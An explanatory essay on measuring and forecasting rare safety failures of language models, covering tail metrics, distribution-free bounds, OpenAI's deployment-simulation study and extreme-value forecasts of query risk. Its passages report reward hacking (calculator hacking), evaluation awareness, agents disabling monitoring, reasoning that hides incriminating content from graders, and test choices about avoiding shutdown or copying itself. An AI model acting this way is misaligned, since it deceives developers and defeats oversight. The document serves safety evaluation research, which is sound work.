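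The choice of summary statistic can greatly change a model's safety score. The software library for StrongREJECT contains several dozen jailbreaks. Suppose a developer tries 40 of them on one request, and one succeeds completely while the other 39 fail. The model's average safety is 97.5%. Its safety at the 90th percentile of harm is 100%, because fewer than a tenth of the attacks work. Its average over the four strongest attacks is 75%, and its worst-case score is zero.

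However, this tail covers only a fixed list of attacks. An attack missing from the list cannot lower the score, and every attack on the list has equal weight whether one user tries it or a million do. Goodness@0.1 summarizes resistance to known attacks better than a plain average does, but it does not estimate how often users will get harmful answers.

OpenAI's later documents use goodness@0.1 inconsistently. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* still includes it, but the o3 and o4-mini card of April 2025 reports StrongREJECT results as the share of outputs that are not unsafe and doesn't mention goodness@0.1 for them. A month later, OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub*, a web page that tracks results across models, again defined the StrongREJECT score as goodness@0.1. The *GPT-5 System Card* of August 2025 went back to reporting the share of outputs that are not unsafe, broken down by type of harm.

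OpenAI's scores for o3 show why the definition matters. The model's StrongREJECT score was 0.97 in April and between 0.985 and 0.995, depending on the type of harm, in August. For the August version of the test, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into prompts from its own refusal tests, and it warned that figures for older models might come from updated versions of those models. The rise could reflect different prompts, a different calculation or a different model, so the higher scores alone don't show that o3 became safer.

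OpenAI reports two other measures in the jailbreak section of its September 2026 GPT-6 Astra card. The first is the share of a fixed set of attacks that the model refuses, with 95% confidence intervals. Attacking models generated the set, and half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. The second is the worst-case score over n attempts, which is stricter than a tail average but does not measure how harmful a successful attack was.

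### Bounds that assume nothing about the tail

A developer who wants to limit a percentile or an expected shortfall needs an upper bound that accounts for random variation in the test sample. Quantile Risk Control, which Jake Snell, Thomas Zollo and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives such bounds without assuming a particular shape for the distribution of harm.

The method sorts the n observed severities and, for each severity x, uses the share of test responses at or below x to estimate the true share. It then lowers the curve of these estimates just enough that, with 95% confidence, the true curve is nowhere below it. The lowered curve gives the highest plausible value of each percentile, and averaging those values over the worst 1% gives an upper bound on expected shortfall. The 95% confidence applies to all percentiles at once, so the developer can examine several measures without weakening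 the guarantee.

How far to lower the curve is the difficult part. The simplest rule, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, lowers it by the same amount everywhere:

√( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

where δ is the accepted chance of error. For 10,000 tests and δ = 5%, this is 1.2 percentage points. The lowered curve then stops at 98.8%, and the method gives no bound at all on the 99th percentile, for which it would need about 15,000 tests. Snell and colleagues therefore use other rules that lower the curve less near its ends, including one that concentrates on the tail.

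The number of tests limits which percentiles any rule can bound, just as it limits what clean tests can rule out. The largest of 10,000 observed severities is a 95% upper confidence bound on the 99.97th percentile, because a harm more common than 3 in 10,000 would probably have appeared. For any higher percentile, the only valid bound at that confidence without further assumptions is the worst possible severity.

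This is a minor inconvenience for a percentile target at 99% and a serious one for expected shortfall. Up to 3 in 10,000 responses could be worse than anything in the sample, and a bound that assumes nothing must give them the maximum severity M. They add

0.0003 × M / 0.01 = 0.03 × M

to the bound on expected shortfall at 99%. For a toxicity score that runs from 0 to 1, that is 0.03, and the bound is still useful. With a maximum of 10,000 it is 300, about three times Model B's true value, so a clean-looking sample could not rule Model B out. If severity has no maximum, neither does the bound. The bounds are therefore informative mainly on capped scales, which are the scales that hide the difference between a bad response and a catastrophe.

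Prompt Risk Control, Zollo and colleagues' method, uses the same kind of bound to choose the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The developer tests several candidate instructions, calculates an upper bound on the chosen measure for each, and keeps only those whose bound is within the limit. Picking the best of many candidates would otherwise tend to favor one that was lucky in the test, so the method divides the permitted chance of error among them. Each extra candidate therefore makes the bounds a little looser.

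In 2025, Catherine Chen and colleagues proposed conformal tail risk control for cases where automatic graders disagree with people. The developer has people score a sample of responses, then withholds any response whose automatic score is above a cut-off, which is set to keep the tail average of the human scores within a limit. Their bounds are tighter than those of the methods above because they use an approximation that becomes exact only as the sample grows. A tail average uses only a small part of the sample, so the approximation needs the most care where harmful responses are rarest.

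All of these guarantees hold only if the test sample comes from the same population as later use. Zollo and colleagues extend their bounds to some cases where the two populations differ, but the developer then needs information about the later population. A bound on the whole population also doesn't guarantee the same bound for each user group. If one user group makes up 0.1% of traffic, every response it receives could be harmful without violating a 99% target.

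### Ranking models by their worst answers

If percentiles and averages leave out so much, ranking real models by expected shortfall should change their order. *SHARP* tests this directly on 11 models, using the same 901 socially sensitive prompts for each. Three AI judges score every response from 0 to 1 on bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability. To avoid a ceiling at 1, the method converts each score h to −ln(1 − h), so 0.9 becomes 2.3 and 0.99 becomes 4.6, and then adds up the four results. Each model's expected shortfall at 95% is the average of these totals over roughly its worst 45 prompts.

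It ran from 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.40 for Llama 3.1 405B. The ranking was almost the same as the ranking by ordinary averages. Of the 55 possible pairs of models, just one changed order:

| | Average risk | Expected shortfall at 95% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 (3.30 to 4.25) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 (3.15 to 3.83) |

The intervals overlap, although that alone does not settle whether the difference is real. The abstract of *SHARP* claims more than twofold differences in tail risk between models with similar averages, but the published results for the 11 models contain no such pair. As an example of a decision that tail risk would reverse, the paper compares GPT-OSS-120B with DeepSeek-Chat, but the two models rank in the same order on both measures.

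The choice of judges affected the models' ranking more than the choice of measure did. Two of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested. Leaving either one out of the panel changed the order of three pairs of models, while switching from averages to expected shortfall changed the order of one.

One reason for the agreement is that the worst prompts contribute much of the average risk, especially when a model is harmless on most prompts. The worst 5% of prompts account for about 54% of average risk for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 19% for Llama 3.1 405B.

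The experiment also measures only fairly common failures. The worst 5% is one prompt in 20, and each model answered each prompt only once. A failure as rare as Model B's catastrophe, at one in 10,000, would have had about a 9% chance of appearing in a model's 901 responses. The near-identical rankings are good evidence that averages and expected shortfall agree about fairly common bad answers to these prompts, but very weak evidence about failures so rare that testing may miss them entirely.

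## Replaying real conversations before release

AILuminate and *SHARP* score responses to prompts that researchers wrote or chose for their difficulty, so a developer can't use either result to calculate how many failures to expect each day. Deployment simulation, a method from OpenAI, comes closer to providing that estimate by giving an unreleased model a random sample of the conversations that people recently had with its predecessor. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the method and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

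### From an old conversation to a forecast

The procedure has five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the old model's reply and everything after it.
2. The new model writes its own reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
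4. OpenAI adds anything important to its list, fixes the instructions for its graders, and measures how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders measure the same behaviours in real conversations with the new model.

Only one reply per conversation is new. Early experiments with several new turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

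The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 with each of the others. The graders looked for 20 categories of behaviour, from hate and extremism to inventing the results of a web search. The sample leaves out business customers, software that calls the model directly, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

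Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides their mistakes. If a grader misses half of all failures both times, the forecast can match the rate measured after release even though the true rate is twice as high.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts come close to real predictions, since the researchers made the others after the fact. They registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and replaced the forecasts in April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

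### How good the forecasts were

The researchers first tested whether the simulation could predict which behaviours would become more common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing test of challenging prompts, which covers nine categories of disallowed content. Among the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 (92%) and the existing test in seven (54%).

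Three of the existing test's six misses concern extremism. The test recorded no extremism failures for any of the four models, so it could not show whether the rate would rise or fall, even though the real rate rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of the ten remaining comparisons and the existing test in seven. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the existing test 16 times.

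Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but some were much further out. These are five of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
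| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than a forecast of no change. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine whose rates changed less.

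The scoring rule partly explains this result. For a forecast p and k cases in N responses, the penalty is

−[k × ln p + (N − k) × ln(1 − p)] / N

which grows as the forecast makes the observed count less likely. Common behaviours dominate the average. Being wrong by a factor of 2.5 about untrue statements cost the simulation more than being wrong by a factor of 21 about calculator hacking. The rule is a reasonable way to compare forecasts overall, but it gives little weight to rare behaviours, however severe they are.

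The appendix to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also reports two corrections that the researchers made after seeing the outcomes, both unfavorable to their method. One fixed a copying error in the old rate for untrue statements, and the other strengthened the forecasts based on the challenging prompts. The simulation still beat those forecasts (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat this result as confirmed.

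### The calculator-hacking error

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, or earning credit in training without doing what the developers wanted. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later audited a simulated GPT-5.1 release, they found calculator hacking, so the method would have caught the problem before release. This is a single case of a fairly common behaviour, so it doesn't show that the audit would detect a rare one.

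The forecast for GPT-5.4 was much less accurate. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall to about a sixth of its previous rate, but it tripled. Across 10 million single-response conversations a day, the forecast rate would produce 170 cases and the real rate 3,520. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because 200,000 replays would contain about 70 cases at the real rate and about three at the forecast rate.

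To find the cause, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the failure rate when GPT-5.4 replies to GPT-5.2's conversations, and r(5.4) for its real rate after release. Then

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket compares the same model in the same simulation on old and new conversations, so it measures the error from outdated prompts. The second compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of conversation, which isolates the error from an unrealistic environment, such as tools that behave differently. The two errors can partly cancel.

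Outdated prompts did not cause an error of more than about 2.5 times in any category, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to run the model and the version ChatGPT uses, which they have since fixed.

That is easier to fix than a change in what users ask, but the full breakdown requires real conversations with the new model, so it comes too late for the release decision. Before release, a developer can simulate the old model on its own conversations and compare the simulated rates with the known ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports a median error from this check of 1.2 times for disallowed content and 1.5 times for misaligned behaviour. The card then compares the new model's simulated rates with the old model's simulated rates,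 which removes any distortion that affects both models equally, but not one that affects only the new model.

The simulation for that card found no calculator hacking. This evidence is weaker because OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to fairly check its previous forecasts, for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described the method as "still experimental", with sometimes significant biases.

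### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Replayed conversations have another advantage, which is that they look like ordinary use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and then its score says little about real use. The researchers measured this evaluation awareness for GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
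|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that it is undergoing an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model's reasoning discusses how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The traditional tests were easy to spot from formats such as exam-style questions. Some real users also give the model puzzles or ask for help with schoolwork, which seems to explain most of the 5.4%.

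In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model reads replies that its predecessor wrote, which could reveal that the conversation is simulated. This doesn't seem to be a serious problem so far, because OpenAI later found very little reasoning about grading or monitoring when GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, continued older conversations. However, this measure only detects reasoning that the model writes down.

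Agents are harder to simulate because one task can involve hundreds of actions on files and outside services. Letting an untested model act on the real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only connections. When a GPT-5.4 grader was shown a real and a simulated continuation and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. Without these aids, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time.

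The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring systems. OpenAI saw a similar increase when its own staff used the model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about 53% fewer flags at that severity or above. But the graders rely on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop could therefore be due to failures the graders no longer detect.

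### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a public substitute. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with recent OpenAI models.

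Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent private conversations, but still useful. In the main paper's analysis of three releases, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with the private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would have the lower rate in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the real rate, even though the conversations took place before that model existed.

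WildChat does worst on behaviours involving tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for six such categories as for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across eight misalignment categories, which include all six, so the direction of the difference is more believable than its size. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting.

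They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank models from four companies, and compared the ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents conversations to provoke severe misbehaviour. For the 11 models that both methods covered, the two agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. This might be because everyday chats reveal a general tendency that also governs severe failures. Sheahan and Carroll suggest, more cautiously, that common problems such as factual errors largely determine Petri's overall scores too, in which case the agreement is no evidence about the tail.

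### How rare a failure the replay can find

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of the method at one case in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that rate would appear once on average in the 200,000 replays, so the figure is close to the detection floor. The method cannot measure that rate well, because one observed case in 200,000 is compatible with any true rate from about one in 8 million to one in 36,000.

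The researchers registered a more demanding threshold for their hypothesis that GPT-5.4 would bring no new kind of misaligned behaviour. They assumed that the audit always notices a behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Dividing a 5% chance of error among ten kinds leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is therefore the rate at which fewer than ten cases would appear only 0.5% of the time. That takes about 20 expected cases, and

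20 / 700,000 = 0.00286%

or one in 35,000. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. But the 700,000 conversations in this calculation took place after release. Before release there were about 200,000 replays, and for those the same rule gives one in 10,000.

| Standard | Failure rate | Failures a day in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| One expected case in 200,000 replays | 1 in 200,000 | 50 |
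| 95% chance of at least one case in 200,000 replays | 1 in 67,000 | 150 |
| Registered threshold, 700,000 conversations after release | 1 in 35,000 | 286 |
| Same rule for 200,000 replays before release | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |

All of these rates are far above the one-in-a-million failure in the running example, which 200,000 replays would reveal with a probability of about 18%. The researchers themselves give the case of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations and a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it is

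1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

A behaviour that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about once a day after release if the model had 10 million conversations a day. A 95% chance of seeing it before release would take 30 million replays, and the audit would then have to detect what might be a single example. The researchers suggest replaying risky conversations more often and correcting for the resulting bias, which could reduce the number of replays needed.

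### Requests that nobody has made yet

Replaying more old conversations doesn't help with situations that never came up in them, and the same is true of any test set that leaves out a kind of conversation. Suppose a new model is the first that people trust to pay their bills. Nobody asked the old model to do this, so even a billion replays would give the new model no opportunity to send money to the wrong account. Sampling risky conversations more heavily doesn't help either, because there are no bill-paying conversations to sample.

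Old requests can still reveal new behaviour if they give the model an opportunity for it. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat because it had a browsing tool during the replay and the old questions were enough to prompt the tool's misuse. Replays are less informative about failures that depend on the model's earlier actions. A replay starts from a point that the old model reached, so it misses a dangerous step that a bolder model would have taken ten actions earlier.

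The four releases in the study were closely related, and the researchers caution that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do. After such a change, the developer has to learn about the new failures from monitoring and users, and can replay those conversations only with the next model.

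## Forecasting worse failures from the worst ones seen

Ordinary tests and replays count failures, so they give only an upper bound on the rate of a failure that never occurs in them. Jones and colleagues get more from the same prompts by estimating each one's query risk, the probability that it produces a harmful response. This distinguishes a prompt that produces a harmful response once in 10,000 tries from one that does so once in a billion, though both would probably look equally safe in a single test. The highest query risks in a test set tend to rise regularly as the set grows, and the method extends that trend to the number of queries a deployed model will receive.

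### From query risks to a straight line

The first step converts each query risk p to a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Riskier queries have higher scores. A risk of 0.01% has a score of −2.22, 5% has −1.10 and 50% has 0.37. The double logarithm spreads out very small probabilities. Every score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so the forecast can never exceed 100%.

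The second step looks at how quickly queries thin out as the score rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ, known as the survival function. In a test set of 1,000 queries, S is about 1/1,000 at the highest score, 2/1,000 at the second highest, and so on. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of S:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.

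Finally, they extend the line. The riskiest of n queries should have a score near the point where S = 1/n, so

−log n = aψ + b, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a

Since −log p = e^(−ψ), the query risk at that point satisfies

−log p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

−log p follows a power law in the number of queries. Each time the number of queries grows by a given factor, −log p shrinks by a fixed factor, so p moves closer to 1.

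Some of the support for the straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Its central theorem concerns the largest value in a big sample. If the distribution of that maximum settles into a stable shape after rescaling, the shape must be one of three, called Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull. Fréchet maxima come from very heavy tails and Weibull maxima from quantities with an upper limit. Many other distributions, including the normal and the exponential, have Gumbel maxima. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β,

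S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)

when ψ is large, so log S is almost a straight line with slope −1/β.

The theorem does not establish that a language model's scores belong to the Gumbel group. Jones and colleagues expect that they do, by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's loss falls steadily as the logarithm of the computing power used rises. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimisation, so −log p might fall in the same way. The analogy is loose, and the main evidence for the line is the accuracy of its forecasts.

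### A worked forecast

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 queries has a query risk of 0.0001 and the fitted slope is −4. Then −log p is 9.21 for that query, and it shrinks as n^(−1/4). For 100,000 queries, which is 100 times as many,

−log p = 9.21 × 100^(−1/4) = 2.91, so p = e^(−2.91) ≈ 5%

| Number of queries | −log p for the riskiest | Its query risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
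| 100,000 | 2.91 | 5% |
| 1 million | 1.64 | 19% |
| 10 million | 0.92 | 40% |

The forecast is sensitive to the slope, which is estimated from only ten points from one test set. If −log p shrank as n^(−1/5), the riskiest of 100,000 queries would have a query risk of 2.6%, and with n^(−1/3) it would be 14%.

Jones and colleagues call the figure in the last column the worst-query risk, and they forecast two other quantities from the same line. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about one query in 31 million has a risk above 50%, so a model with 10 million conversations a day would receive such a query roughly every three days. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. For 100,000 queries it is about 28%, higher than the 5% risk of the worst query, because the risks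 of many moderately risky queries add up.

If the line holds throughout the tail, it also gives the average failure rate, which here is 3.3 in a million, or 33 failures a day across 10 million daily conversations. About 98% of those failures come from queries riskier than any of the 1,000 tested. A developer who averaged the risks of the tested queries would therefore usually underestimate the rate badly.

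### How accurate the forecasts were

The first set of experiments concerned misuse. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts designed to extract the answer. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and checked them against 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained as assistants.

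In most of these experiments, "failure" meant producing one particular sentence containing the harmful information, or a key word within that sentence. The researchers could calculate the probability of failure exactly from the model's token probabilities, without sampling any responses. This made large experiments practical, but it doesn't count any other wording of the same answer.

The second set concerned misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. This time the researchers varied the system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives a model), writing about 100,000 versions for different industries and tones.

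The baseline, a log-normal method, fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set and estimates the extremes from that fit. It extrapolates from typical queries instead of the riskiest ones. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Average error, straight line | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
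| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The straight line did better in every row, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Of the misuse forecasts of worst-query risk, 72% were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have missed by several orders of magnitude on average. Many of those misses are harmless, because some of the probabilities were as small as 10^−40, and forecasting 10^−35 instead, an error of five orders of magnitude, would not affect any decision. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

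The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The straight-line method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of misuse forecasts, and the log-normal method did so in 72%. For the misaligned choices, the figures were 24% and more than 90%. However, the two methods were about equally accurate when the researchers scored each system prompt on a group of ten questions instead of one.

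Much of the error comes from chance in which queries end up in the test set. Averaging the behaviour-frequency forecasts over many test sets of the same size halved the error, but a developer with only one test set can't do this. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries also helped, reducing the average error in worst-query risk by 0.68 orders of magnitude, though it barely improved the log-normal method.

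A smaller experiment came closer to how a developer would use the method. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, for 10,000 prompts, and counted a response as harmful if it contained the key word anywhere. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst one in the test. When no test query had a risk above 50% but a later one did, the method predicted this 75% of the time, though that figure doesn't account for false alarms.

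Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to plan automated red teaming. With a fixed budget, a developer can have a cheap model write many attacks or an expensive model write fewer, better ones. The forecasts identified the option that produced the riskiest query 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

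All of these tests extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, because the researchers needed to measure the true answer. They argue that reaching billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. The extra distance on the plot is small, but nobody has checked that the line stays straight there. Going from the developer's 10,000 tests to one day's 10 million conversations already spans three orders of magnitude, and a year of traffic adds another two and a half.

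### Why the forecast usually errs on the high side

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors come from. Their formula for the highest score in deployment is

forecast − actual = T + C − G

plus a remainder that is small for many kinds of tail. T is the rank term, C the curvature term and G the occupancy term, which covers missing failure modes. A positive total means that the forecast is too high.

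The rank term arises from treating the riskiest of 1,000 queries as a one-in-1,000 query. Its true rarity varies between test sets and averages about one in 1,800 on a logarithmic scale. The tenth-riskiest query is much closer to its assumed rarity, so the fitted line reaches high scores too early and rises too steeply. With ten points and a deployment 100 times as large as the test set, the forecast is too high, on average, by about 1.5 times the score increase per unit increase in log n. In the worked example, an error of this size would turn an actual worst-query risk of 5% into a forecast of about 13%.

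This bias is the same for every model, apart from the scale of its tail. It grows as the forecast extends further, which fits what Jones and colleagues observed in their red-teaming experiments. Statisticians can remove the average bias by assigning slightly different rarities to the ten points, but random variation remains. Schwarzer and Niekum caution against relying on the bias as a safety margin, because its size depends on the number of points, the length of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail. A developer who wants a margin can add one to an unbiased forecast.

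The curvature term depends on the model. The forecast is too high if high scores become rare faster than a straight line predicts, and too low if they become rare more slowly. Curvature can occur even within the Gumbel group. Normally distributed scores have Gumbel maxima, yet a line that touches their curve at the one-in-1,000 point overshoots the one-in-100,000 point by about 0.2 standard deviations. With a heavier tail, such as that of a Pareto distribution, the line undershoots.

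### A failure mode that the tests lack

A more serious error occurs when the riskiest queries are of a kind that the test set happens not to contain. Suppose a failure mode affects one query in 10,000. The probability that it is missing from 1,000 tests is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 90%

but it should turn up about ten times in 100,000 queries. The ten highest test scores then all come from ordinary queries, and the line describes only those.

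In the worked example, ordinary queries cause 3.3 failures per million. If the model always fails on the missing kind, those queries add 100 per million. For 10 million conversations a day, the forecast would be 33 failures, but the actual number would exceed 1,000. No one could detect this from the test scores, since the ten points could still lie on a perfectly straight line.

Running more tests helps only gradually. The developer's 10,000 tests would still have a 37% chance of missing this one-in-10,000 mode. If the mode appeared once or twice, those points would tilt the line, and the forecast would depend heavily on how many there were. The line describes the mode alone only when all ten of the highest scores come from it. To be reasonably sure of that, the developer would need well over 100,000 tests.

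Forecasts can also be too low on prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from WildChat and scored each by the probability that the model's response began with an offensive word. The forecast underpredicted the highest risk for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. They chose that example to show a large error, but it extrapolated by only a factor of eight, far less than the experiments on Claude did.

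The WildChat result shows that a developer can't assume the method will err towards caution, as the earlier finding suggested. In the misuse experiments, one model wrote all the prompts for a question from the same instructions, so the prompts were probably more alike than those of real users. The WildChat result doesn't show how often forecasts of serious harm would be too low, because an offensive first word is a narrow measure of harm and the eleven models come from just two families.

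### Forecasting without the straight line

Angell and colleagues avoid the assumption about the shape of the tail. They ask how likely it is that at least one of n new queries will have a query risk above a threshold τ. If F(τ) is the share of queries at or below the threshold, the answer for independent queries is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

They estimate F(τ) directly from the test queries. For instance, if one of 2,300 test queries exceeds the threshold, the chance that at least one of 5,400 new queries will do so is about 90%.

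To test these forecasts, Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword each of 309 harmful requests from StrongREJECT in 25 ways, without adding any jailbreaks. They estimated the query risk of all 7,725 versions and put a random 30% in the test set. The forecasts for the other 70% closely matched the measured risks across a range of thresholds. Each query risk was the probability of any response that the grader judged harmful, which is closer to what developers care about than the probability of a fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues suggest using such estimates in the straight-line method too, since their estimator produces them with much less computation.

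The method can estimate how often the worst risks already seen will recur, but it can't predict worse ones. If no test query exceeds the threshold, F(τ) is 1, and the forecast is zero however many queries follow. The experiment's deployment set was also only a little over twice the size of its test set. Because the researchers split the rewordings at random, almost every request had versions in both sets, so the experiment tested new wordings of familiar requests more than new requests.

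### Training a model to fail predictably

Neither forecast can account for a failure mode that is missing from the sample. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if scores on common queries carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common ones will work. They therefore fine-tune the model (train it further) until the straight-line forecast is accurate, instead of changing the forecasting method.

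At each training step, they randomly split many queries into a small set to represent the test and a large set to represent deployment. They fit the line to the small set, compare its forecasts with the highest scores in the large set, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error. A second part of the training objective keeps the model's ordinary behaviour close to what it was.

A model can also become more predictable by becoming uniformly dangerous. In one trial without a safeguard against this, the forecast error fell sharply while the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment that would directly raise a query's risk score.

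Schwarzer and Niekum built two test environments in which a rare, risky kind of input was usually missing from the small set. In the password game, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters was told never to reveal a password. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that a program optimised against the model, so a set of 44 prompts usually had none and a set of 891 usually had at least one. In the gridworld, a simple agent had to reach a goal on a map, and about one map in 700 contained many traps.

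| Approach | Reduction in squared forecast error, password game | Reduction, gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Training for predictability | about 60 times | 14 times |
| Training to reduce risk directly | less than 6 times | 15 times |
| Correcting the forecasts afterwards | less than 6 times | 6 times |
| Training for predictability, then correcting | about 75 times | 52 times |
| Training to reduce risk, then correcting | less than 6 times | 26 times |

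A 60-fold reduction in squared error is roughly an eightfold reduction in error. Training for predictability also reduced the highest probability of leaking the password by some 40 orders of magnitude, about as much as direct risk training. In the gridworld, it was no better than direct training until the researchers added the correction.

On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts failed, and the models stopped giving normal replies. The researchers had applied the part of the objective that protects ordinary behaviour to the wrong token. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of new prompts, and left the models answering normally.

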